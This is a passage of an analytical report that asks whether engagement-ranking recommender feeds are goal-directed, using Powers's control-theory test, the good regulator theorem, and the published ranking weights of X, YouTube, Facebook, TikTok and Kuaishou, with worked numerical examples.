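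Even a marble in a bowl shows both signs. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it returns there if you flick it. Nagel accepted that almost any process that restores an equilibrium would qualify, so he added a requirement that Okasha traces to Sommerhoff. The variables involved must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A pendulum fails because its angle fixes the force that pulls it back, which equals its weight times the sine of the angle. Nagel contrasted this with a steam engine's governor, a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and so reduce the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the weights.

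In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Mark Bedau tries six versions of this requirement and rejects them all. If at least two independent variables must affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies when its length changes with the air temperature. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies when there is a magnet underneath. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds to the blood and not to the other. In reply to the example of disconnecting the governor, Bedau says that slicing the sides off a bowl equally disconnects a marble from its equilibrium.

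This last reply seems weaker than the others. Slicing the bowl removes the surface that pushes the marble back, but disconnecting the governor leaves the boiler, valve and wheel working. An engineer could reconnect the governor to hold another speed, or even to make the engine race. However, this is a difference in mechanism, so Nagel can't appeal to it while judging systems purely by their behaviour.

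Bedau concludes that a marble in a bowl has no goal because its return to the bottom has no value to anybody. It would have value to an animal whose organ of balance was a marble in a bowl. On this view, a thermostat left on in a house would lose its goal when the last person moved out, even though it kept correcting the temperature exactly as before. This makes the view awkward for anyone who wants to predict what a machine will do.

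### Powers's equations

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, took a different approach and measured how strongly a system opposes a disturbance. He treated an organism as a connection between two physical quantities in its surroundings:

qo = f(qi)

qi = g(qo) + h(qd)

The input quantity, qi, is something that affects the organism's senses, such as the position of a spot on a screen. The output quantity, qo, is something the organism does, such as moving a handle. The disturbance is qd. The function f describes how the organism's output depends on its input. The other two functions describe how the environment affects the input, where g is the effect of the output and h is the effect of the disturbance.

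Let qi* be the input when there is no net disturbance, and qo* the output that goes with it. Suppose the output changes by U units for each unit of change in the input, and each unit of output changes the input by V units. Then

qo − qo* = U(qi − qi*)

qi − qi* = V(qo − qo*) + h(qd)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

qi − qi* = UV(qi − qi*) + h(qd)

and therefore

qi − qi* = h(qd) / (1 − UV)

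The product UV is the loop gain. The last equation gives the part of the disturbance that still reaches the input once the system has responded. If a disturbance would move the input by 10 units on its own, the results are:

| Loop gain | Change that remains in the input |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0 | 10 |
| −1 | 5 |
| −9 | 1 |
| −30 | 0.32 |

Powers used the loop gain to distinguish three types of system. When the loop gain is zero, the organism's behaviour doesn't affect what it senses, so a disturbance has its full effect on what it senses. Psychologists assume this when they describe behaviour as a chain from stimulus to response. Powers thought it almost never happens outside an artificial experiment, because an animal's movements nearly always change what it sees or feels.

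With a positive loop gain, the system's behaviour adds to the disturbance. The system can be stable only if the gain is below 1. At 1 or above, it runs away or oscillates instead of settling, so the equation's answers are meaningless. Powers expected positive loops to be rare in nature, because useful amplification needs a gain so close to 1 that muscle fatigue could disrupt it.

A negative loop gain makes the system oppose the disturbance. At a loop gain of −30, the output cancels about 9.68 units of a 10-unit disturbance, leaving 10/31, or about 0.32. The input therefore stays close to qi*, which acts as the reference value.

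A loop with a gain of −30 can be stable if its output changes gradually enough. The earlier heater overshot with a gain of only −3 because it delivered its whole correction before measuring the temperature again. Powers had the same problem when he calculated his loop one step at a time, and fixed it by letting the output move only part of the way to its full response at each step. Suppose the input is 10 units too high. The full response would be 300 units in the other direction, but if the output moves only 1/31 of that distance, it supplies 9.68 units and leaves an error of 0.32. The full response to 0.32 is 9.68, which the output is already supplying, so the system has settled. In this example, the output can move any fraction of the distance below 2/31 at each step without oscillating endlessly.

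When the loop is strong, the output is whatever cancels the disturbance, and the details of f hardly matter. Powers gave the example of a bird whose eyes can't move in its head. As an insect crosses its view, the bird turns its head by exactly the angle the insect moves. This relationship comes from the geometry, because turning the head one degree shifts the image as much as the insect moving one degree does. A psychologist might mistake it for a description of the bird's nervous system, an error Powers called a behavioural illusion.

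### People and cursors

Powers tested his account on practised volunteers, who used a handle to move a cursor up and down a screen. A computer added a slow random disturbance, so the cursor's position was the sum of the handle's position and the disturbance. The volunteers could see the cursor but not the disturbance.

When Powers asked volunteers to keep the cursor level with the centre of the screen, its root-mean-square error was typically about 2% of the full scale. The handle's movements almost mirrored the disturbance, with a correlation normally between −0.99 and −1, but the correlation between the cursor and the handle was normally below 0.1. A researcher looking for the cause of the handle movements would probably have dismissed the cursor, even though the volunteers could detect the disturbance only through it. Powers estimated from simulations that the loop gain had a magnitude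 of at least 30 for most volunteers.

The results were the same when volunteers chose a different position for the cursor. They could also keep the cursor moving in a slow rhythm, while the handle moved irregularly. A recording of their hand movements alone would not have shown the pattern they were maintaining. In another experiment, Powers made the handle's effect on the cursor only a third as large near the centre of the screen as at the edges. The error stayed at about 2%, and most people didn't notice the change.

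Powers concluded from such results that control systems control what they sense, not what they do. For example, if someone puts a lamp beside a thermostat's thermometer, the heater stays off and the room gets cold, while the temperature at the thermometer remains close to 20 degrees. People say that a thermostat controls the room's temperature only because its thermometer is usually at the same temperature as the room.

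It also explains Powers's complaint about Wiener's diagram of the feedback loop. The arrow labelled "input" in that diagram is the reference signal, which an engineer sets from outside. Powers thought psychologists had mistaken it for a stimulus and so looked for the organism's purposes in its surroundings.

In these experiments, Powers asked people to control something, and his equations fit their behaviour very well. Because he gave them that task, the experiments can't show how much of ordinary behaviour is control.

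### The test for a controlled variable

In a further experiment there were four cursors side by side, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved all four, but it moved the first and third in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. Each volunteer picked one cursor and held it still. To find out which, Powers used a test that works on other systems too:

1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
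2. Predict how much a disturbance would change the variable if the system did not oppose it.
3. Apply the disturbance, or wait for one to occur.
4. Compare the actual change with the prediction. If they are about the same, guess another variable.
5. If the variable changed much less than predicted, check that the system can sense it and can affect it.

For the cursors, Powers compared variances. If the handle and the disturbance moved independently, their variances would add up. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 10 units. The expected variance of the cursor is then 100 + 100 = 200. If the cursor's actual standard deviation is 2 units, its variance is only 4. Powers combined the two in a stability factor:

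S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

In this example S is about −6. A value near zero means the system doesn't control the variable, and a positive value means its behaviour makes the variable less stable. In the experiments S was typically between −4 and −9 for a cursor that someone was controlling. For the other cursors it was close to zero in ten-minute runs. For the last step, Powers covered each cursor with a strip of cardboard. The cursor that the volunteer had been holding still began to wander when it was covered, but covering the other three made no difference.

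If a guess about what a system controls turns out to be wrong, the system may still be controlling something else. When Powers asked people to hold some other aspect of the display constant, some kept the first and fourth cursors level with each other. Both cursors moved about the screen, but the distance between them stayed the same. Someone who tested only the positions of single cursors would have missed this.

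### Where the test misleads

Passive equilibrium can look like control if the prediction is wrong. A heavy wardrobe stays put under a push that would move a chair, and an observer who ignored friction might think the wardrobe was regulating its position well. A prediction that includes friction matches what the wardrobe does. Similarly, a prediction that includes the slope of the bowl accounts for the marble's return. Such predictions are easy to make for furniture, but for a market or a crowd, nobody may know how much a variable would have changed without control, and then the comparison in step 4 means little. The last step, covering the sensor, gives some protection against this mistake because a passive object like a wardrobe has no sensor.

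A system can also reach the limit of its capacity. Suppose a heater can keep a house at most 25 degrees warmer than the air outside. If it is 10 degrees outside, the heater easily holds the house at 20. If it is −10, the heater runs continuously but the house only reaches 15, and each further degree of cold outside cools the house by another degree. Someone who tested the heater only in such cold weather would conclude that it didn't control the temperature.

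Maximisers cause a deeper problem, because the test is for variables that a system holds steady. If you push aside a solar panel that turns to face the brightest light, it turns back, so its angle passes the test. If a cloud halves the panel's electricity output, the panel cannot restore it, so the output fails the test, even though the designer wanted to maximise it. A better experiment would be to move the maximum, say by using a mirror to make the brightest light come from somewhere else, and see whether the panel follows.

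Even then, the light and the electricity would rise together, and correlated variables are hard to tell apart. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day and so keep the light around them roughly constant. Experiments with lamps can show that they respond to light, but Okasha says the benefit probably lies in something that varies with the light, such as the risk from predators. The test correctly identifies what the plankton control, but not why natural selection favoured the behaviour.

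Side effects can be as steady as the controlled variable. A thermostat that holds a living room at 20 degrees also keeps the pipes in the wall from freezing. Opening a window would chill the pipes if the heater didn't respond, so the pipes' temperature passes the first four steps. It fails the fifth because packing ice around only the pipes doesn't make the heater respond.

The fifth step also excludes some systems that Sommerhoff would have included. A heater that responds only to an outdoor thermometer can, if well adjusted, hold the rooms near 20 degrees in all sorts of weather. Its output is directively correlated with the weather. But if someone lights a stove indoors, the heater doesn't adjust and the house gets too hot. By Powers's test, it doesn't control the indoor temperature at all. Sommerhoff's definition applies to each source of disturbance separately, which seems more accurate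 here, though an observer then has to state which disturbances the claim covers.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

A system that holds a variable steady in changing conditions may seem to need some knowledge of its surroundings. Conant and Ashby offered a proof of this, usually called the good regulator theorem, but they proved something much weaker than the claim that every good regulator must contain a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, still states the theorem in that strong form.

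They considered a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator chooses an action in each state, perhaps at random, and the state and action together determine the outcome. They called regulation successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over outcomes, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

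A successful regulator keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible, so all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that two actions taken in the same state led to different outcomes, with overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The entropy would be about 0.97 bits. By choosing the action that leads to the more likely outcome more often, the regulator could shift the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 and reduce the entropy to 0.88 bits, so the original entropy wasn't the minimum. Since all the actions taken in a state have the same outcome, one of them can replace the rest, and the simplest successful regulator has one fixed action for each state of the system.

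In the theorem, "model" means only that list of actions. For a room that can be cold, mild or hot, the list could be "heat, do nothing, cool". It needn't include anything about how rooms warm up. The actions could even all be the same, if one action worked in every state. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that more complicated regulators can do equally well without being models. Their measure of success is also odd, because a regulator that always left the room at 5 degrees would have the same zero entropy as one that always left it at 20. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes that the theorem is of little immediate use for neural networks, since its premises are unlikely to hold in practice.

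Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle. Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that it applies to linear systems that cancel a whole class of disturbances perfectly and robustly. The controller of such a system must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. For a constant disturbance, this copy can be very simple. The half-correcting heater settled at 18 degrees when the window was open. It could bring the room back to 20 if it also kept a running total of past errors and used it to keep increasing its output while any error remained. The running total is the required "model" of the open window.

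Ruffini's own version doesn't assume linearity. He measures the complexity of a system's behaviour by the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, and calls a regulator good if the behaviour is simpler with the regulator on than with it off. Let Δ be the reduction in complexity and M the information the regulator shares with its surroundings, both in bits. He proves that the probability of any pair of regulator and surroundings, given the observed behaviour, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ), so the limit halves for each bit that M falls below Δ. Ruffini infers that good regulators very probably share a lot of information with their surroundings. But there may be a great many pairs that share little, and a limit on each one doesn't limit their total probability. There is also no general way to compute the length of the shortest program, so any practical use of the result would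 rely on estimates.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result that covers every good regulator but uses a weaker notion of having a model. An observer first chooses which conditions count as good. A regulator is good if, from some starting point, it and its surroundings stay in those conditions indefinitely. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the regulator as a belief about its surroundings. For example, if a heater is on only when the room is between 18 and 20 degrees, the observer can treat "on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that the observer can always assign these beliefs so that they change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new information.

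They stress that the observer supplies both the goal and the beliefs, and that the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator of a door, but it has only one internal state and so only one belief, which never changes. A detective who rules out suspects one at a time has beliefs that change with each clue. To tell which a regulator resembles, an observer has to track how its internal state changes with what it senses, and Powers's test doesn't measure internal states.

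## What deployed recommenders optimise

Powers's test starts with a guess about which variable a system controls. For a feed, the scoring rule is a good place to look for that variable, because engineers have to write it down and some companies have published theirs, with X publishing the most.

### X's formula

Twitter, now X, first released ranking code in March 2023 and released a rebuilt version in 2025. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that all thirty ranking weights in the 2025 version had a default value of 0.0. X set the real values while the system was running and kept them private. Readers of the code could see which reactions X predicted, including whether someone would take a screenshot, but not which ones raised a post's ranking.

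In August 2026 X published more of its ranking code, as Bell (2026) reported in *X is testing a tool*. This time the release included working weights, which Antipov (2026) lists in the Russian-language *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The basic score of a post is still a weighted sum of one viewer's predicted reactions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a predicted probability, except for viewing time, where it is a predicted number of seconds, and each w is the weight on that prediction. Bekavac and Mayer count fifteen predictions in the 2025 code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the August 2026 code with the help of AI, counts about sixty.

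Suppose a viewer could see post A, from an account they follow, or post B, from a stranger. The weights below are X's from August 2026, and the predictions are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Prediction for A | Points for A | Prediction for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.0500 | 8% | 0.0400 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.0500 | 3% | 0.1500 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.2% | 0.0400 |
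| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 10 s | 0.0400 | 15 s | 0.0600 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.0432 | 0.2% | −0.0864 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 | 0.005% | −0.0117 |
| Total | | | 0.1145 | | 0.1919 |

X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, which lowers B's score to 0.1439, still above A's. But if the ranker predicted a 0.3% chance of a "not interested" response to B instead of 0.2%, a difference of one response in a thousand showings, B's final score would be 0.1115 and A would rank first.

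The weight on a predicted reply can also depend on whether the viewer and the post's author follow each other. In July 2026 X began to favour posts from such mutuals (Hutchinson 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code adds 15 to the reply weight for mutuals' original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. If A's author and the viewer were mutuals, A's score would rise to 0.2645.

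The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will react in each way, not the number of reports or likes a post has received. When the weights came out, many people misread them, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction to the code the next day. According to Antipov, they explained that a report is on average over a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect. On those figures, the average report term is less than half the size of the average like term. The weights therefore reflect how rare a reaction is as well as how much X values it, so they don't directly show X's priorities.

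The listed reactions are all things a viewer does with the post or its author, mostly within minutes of seeing it. The list doesn't include returning to X the next day. Following the author comes closest, since a new follow changes later feeds, but X gives the 4 points for the follow itself, not for its later effects.

### What X's staff decide

After computing the sum, X applies rules that limit the effect of a high score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts never keep less than 25%. X can also move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to about fifteenth place. Another step separates similar posts, which Antipov describes as deliberately giving up some score for variety. So X doesn't simply show the posts with the highest predicted engagement. Its staff may have chosen these rules because a varied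 feed keeps people coming back, but we can't tell that from the rules alone.

Some choices had little to do with what viewers would enjoy. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies these multipliers, but the checkmark is still an input to the ranker and may raise or lower its predictions by an amount that can't be determined from the code.

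X keeps adjusting its weights. In the code from early December 2026, Mick found that the weight for a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. He also found that X could predict whether a viewer would finish a video but gave that prediction a weight of zero, so it added nothing to a post's score. In October, Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

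Mick also describes X's labelling of posts that fish for replies. According to X's documentation, predicted replies to a post with this label don't count towards its rank in the home feed. He couldn't confirm that the rule was on, because the final switch for it isn't in the public code. Such a rule makes sense only if replies are a proxy for something else, such as real conversation, because if replies were the goal in themselves, there would be no reason to discount the ones that authors had begged for.

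Changing the weights may affect rankings less than the attention paid to them suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation and then substituted the August 2026 weights. The two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.995, despite the much lower reply weight. Li and Gao think the decision to add the terms together matters more, because many predicted likes can then make up for a lack of predicted replies. They tried a rule that cuts a post's whole score when its predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold. This rule reduced the exposure of posts linking to unreliable sources more than any of the 2,083 sets of weights they tested.

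All this holds for the published code. Bekavac and Mayer point out that X's settings can differ between experimental groups, so two users may have different formulas on the same day. Outsiders also can't check whether a company runs the code it discloses.

### Watch time, comments and daily users

In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin explained that ranking by clicks promotes videos that people open and soon abandon. They trained YouTube's ranker to estimate watch time instead, by changing how much each example counted in an ordinary click model. An ignored video counted once, while a clicked video counted in proportion to the time the user spent watching it.

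Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 20 people watch it for 300 seconds each. An ordinary click model would learn odds of 20 to 980. If each click is weighted by its watch time in seconds, the model learns odds of 6,000 to 980, or about 6.1. The average watch time per showing is 6 seconds, so the odds are close to the expected watch time when clicks are rare.

By 2019 YouTube ranked videos on several targets. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, by Zhe Zhao and colleagues at Google, divides them into engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The system multiplied its predictions for these targets, using weights that engineers tuned by hand. Because the predictions are multiplied, a very low one pulls down the whole score, and high ones can't make up for it as easily as they can in X's sum.

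Facebook made the best-known change of objective. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing its product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* used internal documents to report the scoring system. A like was worth 1 point, a reshare without added text 5, and a "significant" comment 30. Facebook also adjusted the points according to how close the two people interacting were.

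Facebook replaced some kinds of engagement with others, although the announcement gave the impression that it was giving up engagement as a goal. Its software couldn't measure whether an exchange meant anything to the people in it, so it relied on the type of interaction and the relationship between them.

Facebook initially gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that staff had lowered the angry face's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. People used Facebook as much as before, so giving weight to the angry face was evidently not necessary to keep them active.

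In 2021 the *New York Times* described an internal TikTok document that contained both the company's goals and a simplified formula of this kind. TikTok's ultimate goal was to add daily active users, and it had chosen to do so by optimising retention (whether people return) and time spent. The formula scored a video by multiplying predictions of likes, comments, playing and playing time by their assigned values and adding the results, but it had no term for retention.

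Retention can still affect the system through the company loop, where staff decide what to launch and see outcomes that the ranker doesn't predict. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a new way TikTok introduced to retrieve candidate videos for particular categories of content. In an A/B test, the first version raised engagement with those categories by 2.38% without significantly changing overall engagement, and TikTok launched it anyway. The next version added 1.77% within the categories and 0.0111% overall, a statistically significant gain.

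If the general measure were viewing time and the average user watched for an hour a day, a change of 0.0111% would be 0.4 seconds a day. No user would notice it, and staff could not have found it by watching people use the app. But with enough users in the test, the company can detect an effect of that size and keep the version that produced it.

### Learning from delayed outcomes

The rankers described so far learn from the user's next reaction. A system can instead learn from an outcome weeks later, but this is harder. A user who returns to an app on Thursday may have seen hundreds of videos on Monday, and the return doesn't show which of them contributed to it. De Pasquale and colleagues write that companies find long-term outcomes difficult to optimise in practice because the data are sparse and the feedback is delayed.

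Spotify reduced the problem by linking later listening to a particular show. Lucas Maystre, Daniel Russo and Yu Zhao, in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), describe a podcast recommender that estimates how much someone will keep listening to a podcast after discovering it. Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return on one day on average if they tried it. They have only a 4% chance of trying a history series, but would return to it on eight days on average. A system that predicts the next reaction would rank the interview show first. Spotify's approach would rank the history series first, because it has 0.04 × 8 = 0.32 expected return days, compared with 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 for the interview show.

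Maystre and his co-authors report that the system substantially improved long-term results in A/B tests. Their system departs from the use of short-term proxies, which they call a "pervasive industry practice".

This method looks months ahead but evaluates one recommendation at a time. It doesn't plan a sequence, such as an easy introduction to history today followed by a demanding series next week. Reinforcement learning is a way of learning such sequences. A reinforcement learning system follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the usual version for media feeds. The situation is a record of the user's recent behaviour, the action is an item or a set of items to recommend, and the reward is some measure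 of engagement, such as a click. The policy should maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

Suppose one video would earn a reward of 1.0 now but only 0.2 at each of the next two steps, because it leaves the user bored. Another would earn 0.6 at all three steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the three steps are worth 1.0 + 0.18 + 0.162 = 1.342 for the first video and 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 = 1.626 for the second. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the first video ranks higher. A ranker that predicts the next reaction behaves as if γ = 0, however accurate its predictions are.

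### How common reinforcement learning is

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote in 2023 that major platforms such as Facebook had already begun to integrate reinforcement learning methods, but De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these methods "remain largely experimental" and that few companies use them in production. The companies' own papers describe several clear deployments, but in most of them reinforcement learning is used for a narrower task than choosing the whole feed.

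YouTube's recommender is the most famous. Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described it in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). Engineers trained its policy, which picked from millions of videos, on logs of what earlier versions had shown. To correct for the old system's choices, Chen and colleagues gave more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one had. A further correction accounted for YouTube showing a page of videos instead of one, and raised viewing time by 0.85% in a live test.

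This system used reinforcement learning on YouTube, one of the world's largest platforms, but its policy was only one of several sources of candidate videos, and a separate ranker decided the final order. Its training also added up rewards over only four to ten hours, which is long enough to include the rest of an evening's viewing but not whether the user is still watching YouTube a month later.

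Facebook's best-documented early use of reinforcement learning was in notifications. In a 2018 paper on Horizon, the company's reinforcement learning software, engineers reported that a model trained with it had replaced a supervised model in deciding whether to send people certain push notifications. This supports Kasirzadeh and Evans's statement that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning, but deciding whether to send a notification is a much smaller problem than choosing posts for a feed.

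Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has come closest to deploying a system that maximises return visits. Qingpeng Cai and colleagues, in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023), trained a policy to minimise the total time between a user's visits. They reported that Kuaishou had fully launched the policy and that it had raised retention and the number of daily users.

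Kuaishou's policy sets the weights for combining other models' predictions of how the user will respond to each video, rather than choosing videos directly. X's ranker makes similar predictions, but staff set the weights by editing a file, for example to change the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708 for a large group of users. Kuaishou's policy, whose explicit reward is retention, can set different weights for each request, according to what has brought similar users back sooner.

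Newer systems rely more on reinforcement learning, but they don't always optimise over a longer period. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single model that generates recommendations in place of the usual sequence of retrieval and ranking. When the report came out, the model handled about a quarter of the requests to the company's two main apps and had increased the time people spent in them by 0.54% and 1.24% respectively. Its training includes reinforcement learning, but much of the reward comes from another model's score for each video, which combines predictions of reactions such as likes and watching. Developers use a similar technique to adjust chatbots to people's ratings. This training can improve the next set of videos without accounting for what the user will do next week.

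X's scoring code from 2026 still computes a weighted sum of predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found one component that experiments. It is a bandit, an algorithm that tries uncertain options to learn which work best. It would choose which little-seen post to promote based on each post's probable rate of likes, but X had it switched off by default.

De Pasquale and colleagues' phrase "largely experimental" is therefore too strong for YouTube in 2019 and for Kuaishou since at least 2023. Their other claim, that such methods aren't widespread in production, fits the published evidence better, though companies describe only the parts of their systems they choose to. Only a few of the documented systems use policies that maximise a long-run sum of engagement, and Kuaishou's is the only one here whose reward is explicitly the user's return to the app.

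## Whether recommenders pursue engagement by these criteria

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heater off once the room is warm enough. The known scoring formulas from X and TikTok have no such target for engagement. In X's formula, a post's score keeps rising with its predicted viewing time, all else being equal. Strictly speaking, there is no error to correct, because an error is the gap between a target and the current value.

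Criteria based on a corrected error or a steady variable are awkward to apply to a system that maximizes something. Read literally, they imply that a feed has a goal if it keeps everyone watching for exactly an hour a day, but not if it keeps everyone watching for as long as it can. People who complain about feeds mostly worry about the lack of a limit.

The people who proposed the criteria were writing about torpedoes, animals and engines, so applying them to feeds takes some new analysis. The control theory and the published views of recommenders come from the literature, but the worked examples about feeds, the verdicts on the three loops and the audit design are original to this report.

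### When a video gets better or worse

Suppose a recommender can offer a user two videos. The user would watch A for 10 minutes and B for 8, so the recommender shows A. Then the user tires of videos like A and would now watch them for only 6 minutes. A ranker with fixed scores keeps showing A and gets 6 minutes, while one that re-estimates its scores switches to B and gets 8. A regulator with a reference value of 10 would also choose B over A, but B leaves an error of 2 minutes, so the regulator would keep searching for something that yields 10.

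If A instead improves to 14 minutes, both rankers show A and get 14. The regulator is now above its target of 10 minutes. It could bring the average back to 10 by showing A a third of the time and B the rest. A parent might like a feed that did this, but a company that sells advertising probably wouldn't build one.

The re-estimating ranker is a maximiser, and its loop gain, in Powers's sense, depends on how good the next-best video is, so it doesn't describe a fixed property of the ranker. When A fell by 4 minutes, engagement fell by only 2, so the ranker seems to have opposed half the disturbance, which corresponds to a loop gain of −1. If B had been worth 9.5 minutes, engagement would have fallen by only half a minute, for an apparent gain of −7. If B had been worth 5 minutes, the ranker would have stayed with A and the gain would have been zero. The gain is also zero when A improves,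 because the ranker doesn't oppose improvements.

A maximiser can also fail to respond when an option improves. Suppose the ranker has switched to B, and A then recovers to 10 minutes. The ranker's estimate for A will stay at 6 unless it shows A again or gets data from other users' reactions. Without some experimentation, a system built to maximise engagement can therefore behave like a fixed rule.

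### Treating the slope as the error

One reply is that a maximiser does have a reference value, but for the slope of engagement instead of its level. The slope is zero at the top of a smooth hill. A system that measures the slope and keeps moving until the slope is zero is correcting an error, and this takes it to the top.

Suppose a company chooses how many posts in every ten come from strangers. Call this number x, and suppose that average engagement in minutes is

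E = 10 − (x − 3)²

The best value of x is 3, which gives 10 minutes. The slope of E is −2(x − 3). If the company changes x by 0.25 times the slope at each step, then

next x = x − 0.5 × (x − 3)

so the distance from 3 halves each time. Starting from 5, x moves to 4, then 3.5, then 3.25, while engagement rises from 6 minutes to 9, 9.75 and about 9.94. If users' tastes change so that the best value becomes 6, x follows. From 3 it moves to 4.5, then 5.25, then 5.625.

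This is the half-correcting heater's equation, with 3 in place of 20 degrees. But nobody has to know or store the number 3, because the system only has to measure the slope.

Control engineers already design systems this way. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods for running an optimisation algorithm in a loop with a physical system, such as an electricity grid. One advantage it lists is that these methods don't need external reference values. In the simplest design, the controller keeps adjusting its output in proportion to the slope of the objective until the slope is zero. It needs to know how its actions affect the result, but it doesn't need to measure the disturbance or have a full model of the system.

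Hauswirth and colleagues say that such a controller fully rejects a constant disturbance, but this means only that it finds the best setting available under the disturbance. Suppose a public holiday lowers engagement by 3 minutes at every value of x. The slope doesn't change, so the company has no reason to move x, and engagement stays 3 minutes lower. The system controls the slope, and engagement would still fail Powers's test.

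Controlling the slope also has the usual problems of feedback, including overcorrection and delay. If the company moved x by 1.25 times the slope, x would go from 5 to 0 and then to 7.5, getting further from 3 each time. Hauswirth and colleagues simulate the effect of delay with a controller that acts on a system with some inertia and two equally good settings. Depending on how strongly the controller reacts, the system settles at one setting or the other, or diverges from both. The researchers conclude that the system must settle quickly compared with the controller, but people's habits may change slowly. Facebook's extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a company that measured the slope after a few weeks would have moved in the wrong direction.

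Some living things also move up a gradient by sensing it. *E-coli reorganization principle* (Powers, 2003) describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food without being able to steer. It swims in a straight line, and every so often it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It delays the next tumble if the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising and tumbles sooner if it is falling, so it travels further towards the chemical than away from it. In a computer version, people who could only choose when a moving dot switched to a new random direction reached a target, on average, at least half as fast as they would have by steering.

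But the slope argument may admit too much. A ball rolling through thick mud moves downhill at a speed roughly proportional to the slope, so its path obeys the same kind of equation as x. Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) drew on this likeness in *Rolling Ball Optimizer* when they named an algorithm for training neural networks. If anything that comes to rest where the slope is zero has a goal, then the maximiser counts as goal-directed, but so does Nagel's marble, which had been excluded.

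*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition includes a ball in a valley. It also includes a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent, because the program will still reach the right answer if someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs. It excludes a satellite, which doesn't tend to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

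Flint then separates these systems by degree. A barrier across the slope stops a ball, but a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. He also asks whether a tiny change would give the system a different target. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory could make it take the ball somewhere else, but no comparably small change to the valley would normally redirect a ball.

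A feed is much easier to redirect than a valley because the part that sets its direction is separate from the part that ranks posts, as a governor is separate from the steam engine it regulates. X's staff can change what the feed favours by editing numbers in a file. If they reversed the sign of the number for reports, the same software would rank posts higher when users were likely to report them.

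The slope argument therefore saves the criterion only if some identifiable part measures the slope, and disabling that part stops the climb while leaving the rest of the system intact. *E. coli* plausibly meets this condition, since without its chemical sense it would tumble at times unrelated to the food. The ball has no sensor to disable, so it doesn't meet the condition. To apply this test, an auditor has to look inside the system or interfere with it, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had hoped to avoid.

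### The serving loop

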